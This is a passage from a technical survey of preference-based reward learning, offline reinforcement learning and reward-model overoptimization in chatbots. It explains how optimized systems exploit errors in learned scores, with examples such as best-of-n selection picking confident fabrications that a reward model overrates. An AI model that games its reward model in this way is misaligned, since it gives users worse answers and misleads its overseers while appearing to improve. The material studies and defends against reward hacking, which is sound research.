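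Knox and colleagues found the same benefit with learned scores. In each of 100 gridworlds, they fitted an advantage function to 100,000 noiseless comparisons and used it as the reward for Q-learning, the far-sighted method from the COACH comparison. This made Q-learning learn significantly faster than it did with the true reward. The greedy agent did better still because it needed no further training. If the learned score is an advantage, full-horizon training uses time and trial runs to relearn what the score already contains.

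These experiments favored greedy choice in several ways. A program generated all the preferences from nearly exact advantages, so the simulated judges looked ahead almost perfectly. Real people misjudge consequences, and a greedy agent inherits their mistakes. The program also stored a separate number for every action in every cell. A neural network extrapolates from familiar situations to new ones, which can make errors cluster in unfamiliar regions where a far-sighted agent might seek them out. A world of ten cells also has few multi-step hacks to discover. The experiments show how an arbitrary constant can mislead a full-horizon agent, but not how often a larger system would exploit a judge's systematic mistakes or how much ability it would lose by being greedy on those judgments.

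### Learning the policy directly

In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) accept the regret model but argue against fitting an advantage function. They call an advantage function consistent if it is the true optimal advantage for some reward function. In the plain setting used so far, that requires the highest advantage in every state to be 0. A program can check this in a gridworld with four moves, but a robot arm has infinitely many movements in each position, so a program can't check them all. Hejna and colleagues also note that earlier methods built on the regret model had been tested only in simple gridworlds.

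Their solution comes from a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards an agent for keeping its behavior varied. In that version, the optimal policy π and the optimal advantage A\* determine each other:

π(a | s) = e^(A\*(s, a)/α), or equivalently A\*(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and α sets how strongly variety is rewarded. An advantage function is consistent only if the probabilities it implies add up to 1 in every state. A function fitted to comparisons usually won't meet this condition, and forcing a large neural network to meet it is impractical. A policy meets it automatically, so Hejna and colleagues train the policy itself, adjusting it until the actions in the preferred clips have higher total log-probabilities than those in the rejected ones, with later steps discounted. This method has no separate score to maximize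 greedily and needs no reinforcement learning afterward.

In version 1 of the corridor, with α = 1, the scores at s1 would correspond to probabilities of e^1.5 and e^0.5. These add up to about 6.1 instead of 1, so no policy can represent them. A policy that keeps the same 1-point gap moves right 73% of the time and bumps the wall 27% of the time, which gives log-probabilities of −0.31 and −1.31. When an agent chooses from a finite list of actions, no log-probability can be above 0, so no loop can have a positive total.

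The method doesn't fix a wrong ranking. With the scores of version 2, the policy would still slightly favor the wall at s1. But it would move right a little under half the time, so it would get past the wall by chance after about two tries on average. The full-horizon agent gets past it by comparing long-run returns.

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. They recorded 2,500 attempts at each task by policies that succeeded about half the time, cut them into clips of 64 steps, and used an expert program to help label the preferences. The most relevant comparison method, P-IQL, learned a score from the same preferences and then maximized it over the long run using only the recorded data. With regret-based labels, that score is an approximate advantage, so P-IQL was maximizing an advantage over the long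 run, which Knox and colleagues had warned against.

When the programs received the positions of the arm and objects as numbers and each clip appeared in only one comparison, the new method beat its rivals on five of the six tasks. When they learned from images, the results were about even. The new method trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used 2.1 million adjustable parameters instead of 9.6 million. Skipping reinforcement learning therefore reduced its performance little or not at all. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because P-IQL had several extra parts that could go wrong, and the labels came from the regret model that the new method assumes.

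The results with human preferences were more mixed. On four simulated walking and hopping tests with 100 or 500 human comparisons each, the new method averaged higher than P-IQL on three. It scored 109 against 89 on one hopping test but only 48 against 72 on one walking test. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking preferences didn't follow the regret model because a single person had made them by following rules set in advance. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, but it fits the rest of the evidence, because a method that relies on people to look ahead will perform worse if they judge in some other way. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) has since applied the approach to language models, on the grounds that people judge an answer against better ones they can imagine.

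Training the policy directly also does not remove the error that comes from limited data. Many policies can explain a limited set of comparisons equally well, and some give high probability to actions that appear in no clip. Hejna and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which favors policies that stay close to the recorded behavior. They found that these policies performed better, since an agent that strays too far from its data reaches situations where nothing it has learned is reliable.

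## Learning from fixed data when the estimates are wrong

The risk of straying from recorded behavior is the central problem of offline reinforcement learning. An offline agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't test actions, so when it does something the recordings don't cover, it relies on estimates it can't check. Researchers have studied how far ahead such an agent should plan and how many times it should try to improve on the policy that produced the recordings.

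### Two ways to leave the data

An agent that is greedy on its scores can drift out of the data by accident. For example, a car might learn to steer from recordings of careful drivers. Its scores are accurate in the middle of the lane and nothing in them favors the verge, but at each step there is a 1% chance that it picks an action that takes it that way. The careful drivers rarely went near the verge, so the scores there are worse and another mistake is more likely. Over 100 steps, a car that always recovered at once would spend about one step off course on average. A car that never recovered would spend about 37, because it would stay off course for every step after its first mistake.

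In repeated optimization, by contrast, estimation errors pull the policy away from the recorded data. The method alternates between estimating the long-run value of each action under the current policy and changing the policy to favor the actions with the highest estimates. Some rarely recorded actions have estimates that are too high by chance, and the new policy favors them. The next round of estimation carries these inflated values back to the states that lead to those actions, so the next policy heads for those states from farther away. Those states have less recorded data, so the errors there tend to be larger, and the cycle continues.

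A longer version of the coin task shows this. Suppose that waiting leads to a choice between a safe option that gives 0 points and a risky one that loses 5 points. The risky option has a mistaken score of 10, and the recorded policy chose it 5% of the time. Under that policy, waiting seems to be worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, less than the 1 point for the coin, so after one round of improvement the agent takes the coin. But that round also changes the agent's policy so that it would pick the risky option after waiting. The second round of estimation therefore values waiting at 10, and the agent waits and loses 5 points. Repeated rounds spread correct scores in the same way, so if the risky option had really been worth 10 points, the agent would have gained them after the second round.

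If the recorded policy had chosen the risky option half the time, waiting would have seemed to be worth 5, and one round would have been enough to mislead the agent. But the recordings would then have contained many examples of the 5-point loss, which would probably have corrected the mistaken score. The first round is relatively safe because a wrong score affects it only in proportion to how often the recorded policy chose that option, and scores are most often wrong for options it rarely chose.

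### How far ahead to plan with an inaccurate model

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that builds a model of its task by counting how often each action led from one state to another. The agent then uses a planning discount factor, γ, to compute the policy that would be best if the model were exact. The paper evaluates this policy in the real task using the task's own discount factor, γ₀, which is at least as high as γ. The planning loss is the largest difference in any state between the value of the best policy and the value of the agent's policy.

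They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ R · [1/(1 − γ₀) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²] · √(ln(2KN/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the largest possible reward, K is the number of state-action pairs, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each pair. N is the number of policies the planner might choose. The formula assumes that no reward is negative and that the agent knows the rewards exactly, so only its model of where actions lead can be wrong.

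The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it disappears when γ reaches γ₀. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which shrinks with more data but grows with the horizon. Part of this growth comes from N. At γ = 0 the planner takes the highest immediate reward in each state, whatever the model predicts, so only one policy is possible (N = 1) unless there are ties. As γ rises, the planner's choice depends more on the model, and more policies become possible. In a task with 10 states and 2 actions, N eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 policies. When more policies are possible, it is more likely that one of them looks best only because of errors in the model.

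To put numbers into the formula, take such a task with rewards of at most 1 and γ₀ = 0.99, so that no policy can be worth more than 100 points. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated N for random tasks of this size and found that it rose gradually from 1 to about 20. With their estimate and δ = 0.05, the bound is as follows:

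| Planning discount factor | Cost of short horizon | Cost of errors, n = 10,000 | Total | Cost of errors, n = 1,000,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 4 | 94 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 18 | 98 | 2 | 82 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 440 | 440 | 44 | 44 |

With 10,000 observations of each pair, the lowest total is near 0.9, and with a million the full horizon is best. These are very loose limits. A guarantee of losing no more than 94 points out of 100 is worth almost nothing, and few designers have 10,000 observations of every action in every state. By Arumugam and colleagues' calculation, the bound favors the full horizon only above about 900,000 observations. (They also write that it favors a discount factor of 0 below 50,000, but the formula puts that threshold nearer 100.)

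In experiments, the effect appears with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action could lead to 5 of the states. For each task they made 1,000 datasets of each size, from 5 to 50 recordings of 10 random steps. The smallest datasets held 50 steps, an average of 2.5 observations for each of the 20 state-action pairs. On average, the best discount factor for planning rose as the datasets grew but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, far below the 0.99 the researchers used to evaluate the agents. It also rose in almost every individual task.

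They found the same pattern in a search program that had an exact simulator but too little time to explore it. The program played a game about collecting rocks and simulated possible futures before each move. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated futures per move, an intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of futures.

### What a shorter horizon does to a plan

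Shortening the horizon isn't the only way to get this benefit. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the random-task experiment with the same result, then kept the discount factor fixed and had the agent plan as if it would sometimes act at random. The results nearly mirrored the earlier ones, with an intermediate amount of randomness working best and the best amount falling as the data grew.

A proof in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) helps to explain the similarity. Suppose an agent plans as if every action had a 10% chance of sending it to a random state. The jump is worth the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. It only reduces the weight of the future predicted by the model to 90% of its usual value. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent therefore arrives at the same policy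 as it would by planning with the original model and a discount factor of 0.891. Shortening the horizon in this way has the same effect as distrusting the model equally everywhere.

Distrusting a model equally everywhere is crude when it is good in some places and bad in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that sets its horizon in each state according to how much model error builds up nearby, and that learns more efficiently as a result. The appropriate amount of distrust also depends on the dataset. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends a lower discount factor when the dataset is small or covers the task poorly. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) found that agents could plan further ahead, with less loss, when the model included accurate knowledge from related tasks.

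The best planning horizon also depends on what the agent can observe. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With perfect sensors, the longest horizon worked best. With slightly noisy sensors, some shorter horizons did better, and with very noisy ones no agent learned the task. The researchers also show that if actions don't affect which state comes next, an agent loses nothing by planning only one step ahead.

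Larger systems also perform best at an intermediate horizon. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with discount factors from 0.9 to 1 and judged it by its undiscounted total reward. It performed best at about 0.99, and they attribute the decline above that to unstable learning in the neural network. In *HaM-World* (2026), a planner uses a learned model to look 6 steps ahead and replans after every real step. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 9% to 86% lower than at the standard setting.

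A model that predicts single steps well can still be a bad basis for long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a navigation test in which the model with the lowest one-step error was the worst of three for reaching distant goals. Three models are too few to establish the cause, especially since they also differed in how much of the past they used.

Almost all of these results favor a short horizon over a very long one, but few favor a single-step horizon. An agent with a discount factor of 0 ignores its model of what comes next, so errors in that model don't affect it, but it also gives up every benefit of planning.

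### Improving on the recorded policy once

An agent can also avoid repeated optimization without ignoring distant rewards. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) estimate the long-run Q-values of the recorded policy, then change the policy once to favor actions with high values. This single round of improvement is the "one step" in their method. The agent chooses greedily based on each action's advantage over the recorded policy, which still accounts for rewards far into the future.

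If the values are exact, one round can't make the agent worse. This is the policy improvement theorem, and the proof is short. Suppose the new policy picks an action with an advantage of zero or more in every state. An agent that follows the new policy for one step and then returns to the old one gains the advantage of that first action. If it follows the new policy for two steps, it also gains the advantage of the second action, and so on to the end of the task. Altogether,

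return of new policy − return of old policy = E[A₀ + γA₁ + γ²A₂ + …]

where A₀, A₁ and so on are the advantages, measured against the old policy, of the actions the new policy takes. If they are 2, 0 and 1 and there is no discounting, the new policy earns 3 points more. None of the terms is negative, so the new policy earns at least as much as the old one.

This formula averages over the states that the new policy reaches, but the recordings show the states that the old one reached. Because of this drift, the new policy may depend on advantages in states where the estimates are poor. Brandfonbrener and colleagues cite a related guarantee that needs only the recorded states but subtracts a penalty for every change in behavior. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty outweighs any possible gain once the new policy shifts more than about 0.5% of its probability to different actions. In practice,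 researchers use a much smaller penalty and tune it by trial and error, so the guarantee doesn't cover the agents they train, though it does explain the method.

A second round needs the values of the new policy, which has made no recordings, so the agent must estimate them from the old policy's data. If each estimate contains an error ε that depends mainly on the data, the learned values are

learned Q = true Q + E[ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …]

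The errors act as extra rewards, and each further round of improvement makes the policy better at collecting them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this iterative error exploitation. They separated it from ordinary distribution shift in an experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. As training went on, the learned values became too high. They then re-estimated the same policies' values from scratch, using new recordings of the old policy. These estimates also became less accurate as the policies moved away from the data, but they didn't have the same upward bias, which showed that the bias came from repeatedly optimizing against the same data.

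They illustrate the problem in a 15-by-15 gridworld. One corner gives a reward of 1 per step, while the cells along two walls give −0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A single try of an action in a wall cell gives a reward above 0 about 31% of the time, but the average of 25 tries is above 0 less than 1% of the time. The policy that generated the data took the best action 20% of the time and otherwise moved at random, so it seldom visited some wall cells. One round of improvement gave the best result, and later rounds moved the policy toward wall cells whose recorded rewards were high by chance.

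The researchers then replaced the 20% of actions that were best with moves toward the bad walls. With this data, several rounds did much better than one. The recordings covered the wall cells well, so the errors there were small. But they contained few visits to the good corner, so the old policy's values gave little indication of where to go. Only further rounds could carry that information across the grid.

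### Benchmark results

D4RL is a standard collection of recordings for testing offline agents. It includes recordings of simulated robots that run, walk or hop, controlled by policies of different quality. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared one round of improvement with five full rounds and with continuous small updates of policy and values, using the same improvement rule each time. The table shows average scores over three robots (HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper), on a scale where random behavior scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

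| Recordings | One round | Five rounds | Continuous updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium policy | 75 | 57 | 59 |
| Medium and expert policies | 102 | 90 | 95 |
| Random policy | 7 | 11 | 10 |

At least one of three one-round variants also beat the best previously published result from multi-round methods on 10 of 16 datasets. *You Only Evaluate Once* (Goo and Niekum, 2021) had independently found that a different algorithm with a single evaluation step was competitive on part of the same benchmark.

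When the recordings came from random behavior, more rounds scored higher. On HalfCheetah, one round scored 6.9, five rounds 13.7 and continuous updates 16.3. More rounds help here because random behavior covers many actions, which keeps the errors small, and because its values are a poor guide to what a competent agent could achieve. But all these scores are low, and when the researchers replaced a small share of the random HalfCheetah recordings with recordings of the medium policy, one round did best. Continuous updates also needed stronger penalties for straying from the data. Without them, the agent often improved at first and then its performance collapsed. For every method, the researchers chose the penalty by testing six settings in the simulator, which a designer can't do if a bad trial would be dangerous.

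Later methods weaken the case for stopping after one round. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the basis of the P-IQL method that Hejna and colleagues used for comparison, learns over many steps without estimating the value of unrecorded actions. Repetition is much less dangerous as a result, because the agent can't assign high values to those actions. As *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains, the one-round method values each state by what the recorded policy typically did next, whereas IQL aims for the best of the recorded actions. IQL can therefore combine good parts of different recordings.

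Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, tested another approach on nine D4RL datasets. They started from TD3+BC, a common method that trains a policy to choose high-valued actions while staying near the recorded ones. They trained a chain of four policies, each departing a little from the one before, instead of a single policy that made one large departure from the data. When the total departure allowed from the data was small, the single policy and the chain scored about the same (67 and 69). At medium allowances the single policy scored 42 and the chain 80, and at large ones they scored 19 and 41.

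This doesn't contradict Brandfonbrener and colleagues, because TD3+BC updates its values continuously, so its single large departure from the data differs from a single round of improvement. In the chain, only the first and most cautious policy affects the value estimates, so errors in the later policies can't feed back into those estimates. At medium allowances, the last policy scored only about 9 points more than the first, so most of the 38-point gain came from keeping the first policy closer to the data. Choi and colleagues also tried longer chains with IQL's value estimates. The longer chains helped on some recordings but ruined policies that had learned well from expert recordings in a single step.

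### How much one round can achieve

One round of improvement can miss good plans even with perfect values, as it did in the coin task when the 10 points were real. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how often this happens in 155 tasks from popular benchmarks (67 based on Atari games, 55 on the game collection Procgen and 33 gridworlds). They computed exact values for every state in each task, and some tasks had more than 100 million states. They then checked whether an agent would act optimally by choosing greedily on the Q-values of a policy that moves at random. They also trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on each task for five million steps.

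| Greedy choice on the random policy's values | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 | 51 |

One round of improvement on random behavior was therefore enough in 104 of the 155 tasks (67%), and in 84% of the tasks that PPO solved. A random policy is about the worst starting point, so these figures suggest that stopping after one round often reduces ability only slightly. Random play can be informative because a good move usually leaves more ways to succeed, even for a player who continues at random.

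For the other tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon, which measures how much of the future an agent must search systematically before random play is a good enough guide to the rest:

H = k + log_A(m)

The agent tries every sequence of k actions, and m is the number of random continuations it needs after each sequence to identify the best action reliably. A is the number of available actions, and H is the lowest value that any choice of k gives. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2, so the required search is on the order of 3¹⁰ instead of 3⁵⁰. Training-time estimates based on H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the time PPO actually needed, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier formula.

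These values were exact, which an offline agent's values never are. Suppose a task has 10 steps with 3 possible actions at each, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1. Under random play, the correct first action is worth 1/3⁹, or about 0.00005, and the others are worth 0. Greedy choice is optimal here, but an error of 0.0001 could make a wrong action look best. The tasks in the study were also deterministic, and the researchers cut many of them to between 10 and 200 steps to keep the calculation manageable. The result supports greedy choice based on long-run value. An agent that considered only immediate reward would fail many of the same tasks.

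### Errors that more data cannot cure

The agents in these studies mostly went wrong because they had too few observations, a problem called estimation error. A learned objective can also be misspecified, meaning it would still be wrong even with unlimited judgments to learn from, for instance because the judges all overlook the same flaw.

Estimation error shrinks as relevant data accumulate. In Jiang and colleagues' formula, 100 times as many observations reduce the loss from these errors to a tenth, from 440 to 44 in the last row of the table. The best horizon therefore gets longer, and with enough data there is no reason to shorten it. The extra data must cover the states that matter, because a million more recordings of careful drivers would still show little of what happens on the verge.

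Misspecification changes the calculation. Suppose the agent has a perfect model of where actions lead, but each learned reward is off by up to e however many judgments it receives. The same reasoning gives a cost of errors of at most 2e/(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

planning loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ₀) − (1 − 2e)/(1 − γ)

For any e below 0.5, this limit falls as γ rises, so the full horizon always has the lowest limit. With e = 0.1 and γ₀ = 0.99, the limit is 99.2 points at γ = 0 and 20 at γ = 0.99. At e = 0.5, the judgments would be useless, since an agent could do as well by guessing 0.5 for every reward. Like the 2eH limits for gridworlds, this limit covers only the worst case, so a short horizon may still help against particular kinds of reward hacking. But the argument for short horizons under estimation error doesn't apply to a wrong objective.

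The usual method for choosing a horizon also fails when the errors are systematic. Jiang and colleagues built a model from two thirds of the recordings, planned with several discount factors, and tested the resulting policies on a model built from the remaining third. They repeated this for each third and picked the discount factor with the best average, which came close to the best fixed choice at every dataset size. This works because chance errors in one part of the data are unlikely to recur in another. But if raters consistently give high scores to answers that agree with them, all three parts contain the same bias, and a policy that exploits it will pass the test.

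## Choosing single replies with a reward model

A biased score can mislead a system that considers only its next action. Chatbots are the best-studied case. Their developers ask people to compare pairs of replies and fit a score, called a reward model, to these comparisons using the formula from the first section. They then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

### A whole reply as one action

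A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, gives the standard training objective, which is to maximize

average score of the replies − β × divergence from the original model

The reward model scores each complete reply. The divergence measures how far the replies have moved from what the model wrote before this training, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. The formula does not include the user's next message or any later reply, so the discount factor over a conversation is 0.

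The training program does look ahead within a single reply. A chatbot writes its reply one token at a time, and PPO, the usual training algorithm, treats each token as an action. But every token earns a reward of 0 except the last, which earns the score of the finished reply, so maximizing the sum of rewards over tokens is the same as maximizing the reply's score. Best-of-n selection skips the token-level learning. The chatbot writes n complete replies, and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

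As noted in the first section, Knox and colleagues find this discount factor hard to justify if the score is a reward but sensible if it is an advantage. The comparisons can't show which it is, because each covers a single reply and the engineers would fit the same score whatever discount factor they had in mind. The algorithm and its code are also the same under either interpretation.

A reward model's score can be read as a reward or as an advantage. Suppose a chatbot could ask a clarifying question instead of answering at once. If the score is a reward, the question scores low now and its benefit comes a turn later, so a chatbot that considers only the current turn's score will rarely ask it. If the score is an advantage, the rater has already counted the better answer the question leads to. Either kind of score can be wrong, since a rater who misses a factual error will overstate an advantage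 as easily as a reward.

### Gold and proxy scores

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how far a chatbot's replies can be optimized for such a score before they get worse. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized a GPT-3 model's replies against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. Both methods had a horizon of one reply.

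They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each reply, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the optimized system is to give it than the original model was, then average over the replies the optimized system gives. Best-of-n makes this easy to calculate. If a reply outscores a share u of the original model's replies, selection makes it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. With n = 4, the very best reply becomes 4 times as likely and a middling one half as likely. Averaging the logarithm gives

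KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL divergence | Typical increase in a chosen reply's probability (e^KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 times |
| 64 | 3.17 | 24 times |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 377 times |

These figures measure how strongly the selection favors some replies over others, but not whether the favored replies are better, so they are the same for an excellent reward model and a useless one.

In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score, two formulas fitted the curves:

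best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

For each method, the constant α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly errors in the proxy reduce the gain. (This β is unrelated to the one in the training objective.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at about n = 147. By n = 1,024 the chatbot has lost 5% of its best gain, and by n = 60,000 about a third. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

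Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to successfully predict results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies were barely better than chance.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 replies, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, so results for single questions don't follow the average curve closely.

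Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence from the initial model than best-of-n to change scores by the same amount. When Gao and colleagues instead compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much alike and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak, so simply picking the top reply was no safer.

Those models are now several generations old, but the pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, with quality measured by GPT-4's ratings. These methods can overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model.

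### Why the highest score disappoints

Best-of-n is fully greedy, so it is fully exposed to the upward bias of the highest noisy score, which the first section described for equally good actions. When replies also differ in quality, only part of the highest score is error. Suppose that the true quality of a reply and the error in its score are independent, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 4 replies then has an average score of 1.46, of which 0.73 is quality and 0.73 is error. The average rises to 3.31 with 64 replies and 4.59 with 1,024, and half of it is still error.

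The winner's score is twice its true quality every time, but the quality still rises, from 0.73 to 1.66 to 2.30. Gao and colleagues prove that when quality and error are normally distributed, the share of the winner's lead in score that reflects true quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. Noise of this kind inflates the score but never makes more selection harmful, so it can't explain the fall they observed, which they attribute mainly to distribution shift. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps.

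True quality does fall in a second invented example. A chatbot's replies are sound 99% of the time, and the reward model scores these at exactly their true quality (average 0, standard deviation 1). The other 1% are confident fabrications with a true quality of −1, but the reward model scores them at 5.

| n | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
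| 4 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 2.25 | 1.36 |
| 64 | 3.60 | 0.76 |
| 1,024 | 5.00 | −1.00 |

When the reward model chooses among only a few replies, they rarely include a fabrication, so it usually picks the best of the sound ones. Among 1,024 replies, at least one is almost certainly a fabrication, and a fabrication gets the highest score and is selected. The reward model would still do well in a test on random samples, because it scores about 99% of replies exactly right.

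Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare choosing the highest-scoring of n replies to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth. They state a theorem that average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. This doesn't hold for every score. Suppose true quality is 1 for the lowest-scoring half of replies, 0 for the next 49%, and 1 for the top 1%, except for the top 0.01%, where it is 0. The average is then 0.51 at n = 1, 0.10 at n = 10, 0.90 at n = 1,000 and almost 0 at n = 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if true quality rises and then falls as the score increases, and a designer who stops increasing n at the first decline in average quality is relying on that condition.

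More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model replies as having normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and prove that

average gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given response is a possible answer to the current prompt. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data-dependent limit by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With error-free labels, a curve of the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, though a plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest proxy.

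Their proof also suggests a safer score, which is a reply's expected true quality given the comparisons. If the comparisons provide no information about a reply, it gets an average score, however impressive it looks. The winning reply is then not overrated on average, so choosing from more replies can't do harm, though it may stop helping. Ordinary reward models extrapolate instead, and give some of their highest scores to the replies for which they have the least evidence.

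### Selecting less greedily

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit how much best-of-n can amplify a reward model's errors. Best-of-n can make a reply at most n times as likely as before, so the average squared error of the score is at most n times as large on chosen replies as on ordinary ones, and the typical error at most √n times as large. If scores run from 0 to 1 and are usually off by 0.05, the error on chosen replies can reach 0.1 at n = 4 and 0.4 at n = 64. At n = 1,024 the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible error, so it guarantees nothing. They also construct tasks in which best-of-n loses about this much. The best n depends on how good the reward model is and how often the chatbot writes a good reply, and a designer seldom knows either.

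One remedy is to choose at random among the replies whose scores exceed a threshold, with probability proportional to the excess. A separate setting limits how much more likely any one reply can become. Generating more replies then neither makes the selection more aggressive nor weakens the guarantee. In tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy leveled off under this method, whereas it declined under best-of-n.

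Khalaf and colleagues studied a similar rule, soft best-of-n, in which each of the n replies has a chance of being chosen that rises exponentially with its score. In an artificial test, they reversed the relation between proxy score and true quality for the top 5% of 60,000 replies. When n was about 50 or more, the tuned rule gave roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-n. But they needed a sample of true scores to tune it, and with enough of those a designer could also find a good n for ordinary best-of-n.

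Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to detect suspect replies one by one. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representations of a chatbot's typical replies. The network makes larger errors on unusual replies, so they subtract its error from the score as a penalty. They train the network on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and test the penalty there and on MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

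| Replies chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Lowest penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical reply worked best. The penalty can also count against a reply that is unusual because it is exceptionally good, as AlphaGo's 37th move was. And it does little about mistakes that raters make when judging ordinary replies.

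### When staying close to the original model fails

The divergence term in the standard training objective is meant to keep the chatbot to replies whose scores are reliable. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the term had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose a chatbot behaves as before except that, with probability 1/t, it gives a reply with a score of t. Its average score rises by about 1. If the original model gave such replies with probability q, the divergence is roughly

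KL ≈ (1/t) · log((1/t)/q)

If the tail is heavy, with q = 1/t³ for example, the divergence is 0.014 for t = 1,000 and 0.00003 for t = 1,000,000, far below the 0.64 of best-of-4. If the tail is light, with q = e^−t, the divergence stays close to 1 however large t gets. Heavy tails also allow the average gain to be arbitrarily large. A reply with a score of a million, given once in 10,000 times, adds 100 points to the average at a divergence of about 0.003.

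If those scores are errors, the chatbot's average score has risen sharply while its true quality and the penalty have hardly changed. The word "catastrophic" in the title refers to this loss of all real improvement, not to a disaster. Kwa and colleagues find the same effect when replies are selected for scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected replies falls back to that of the original model, because almost all of them owe their high scores to error.

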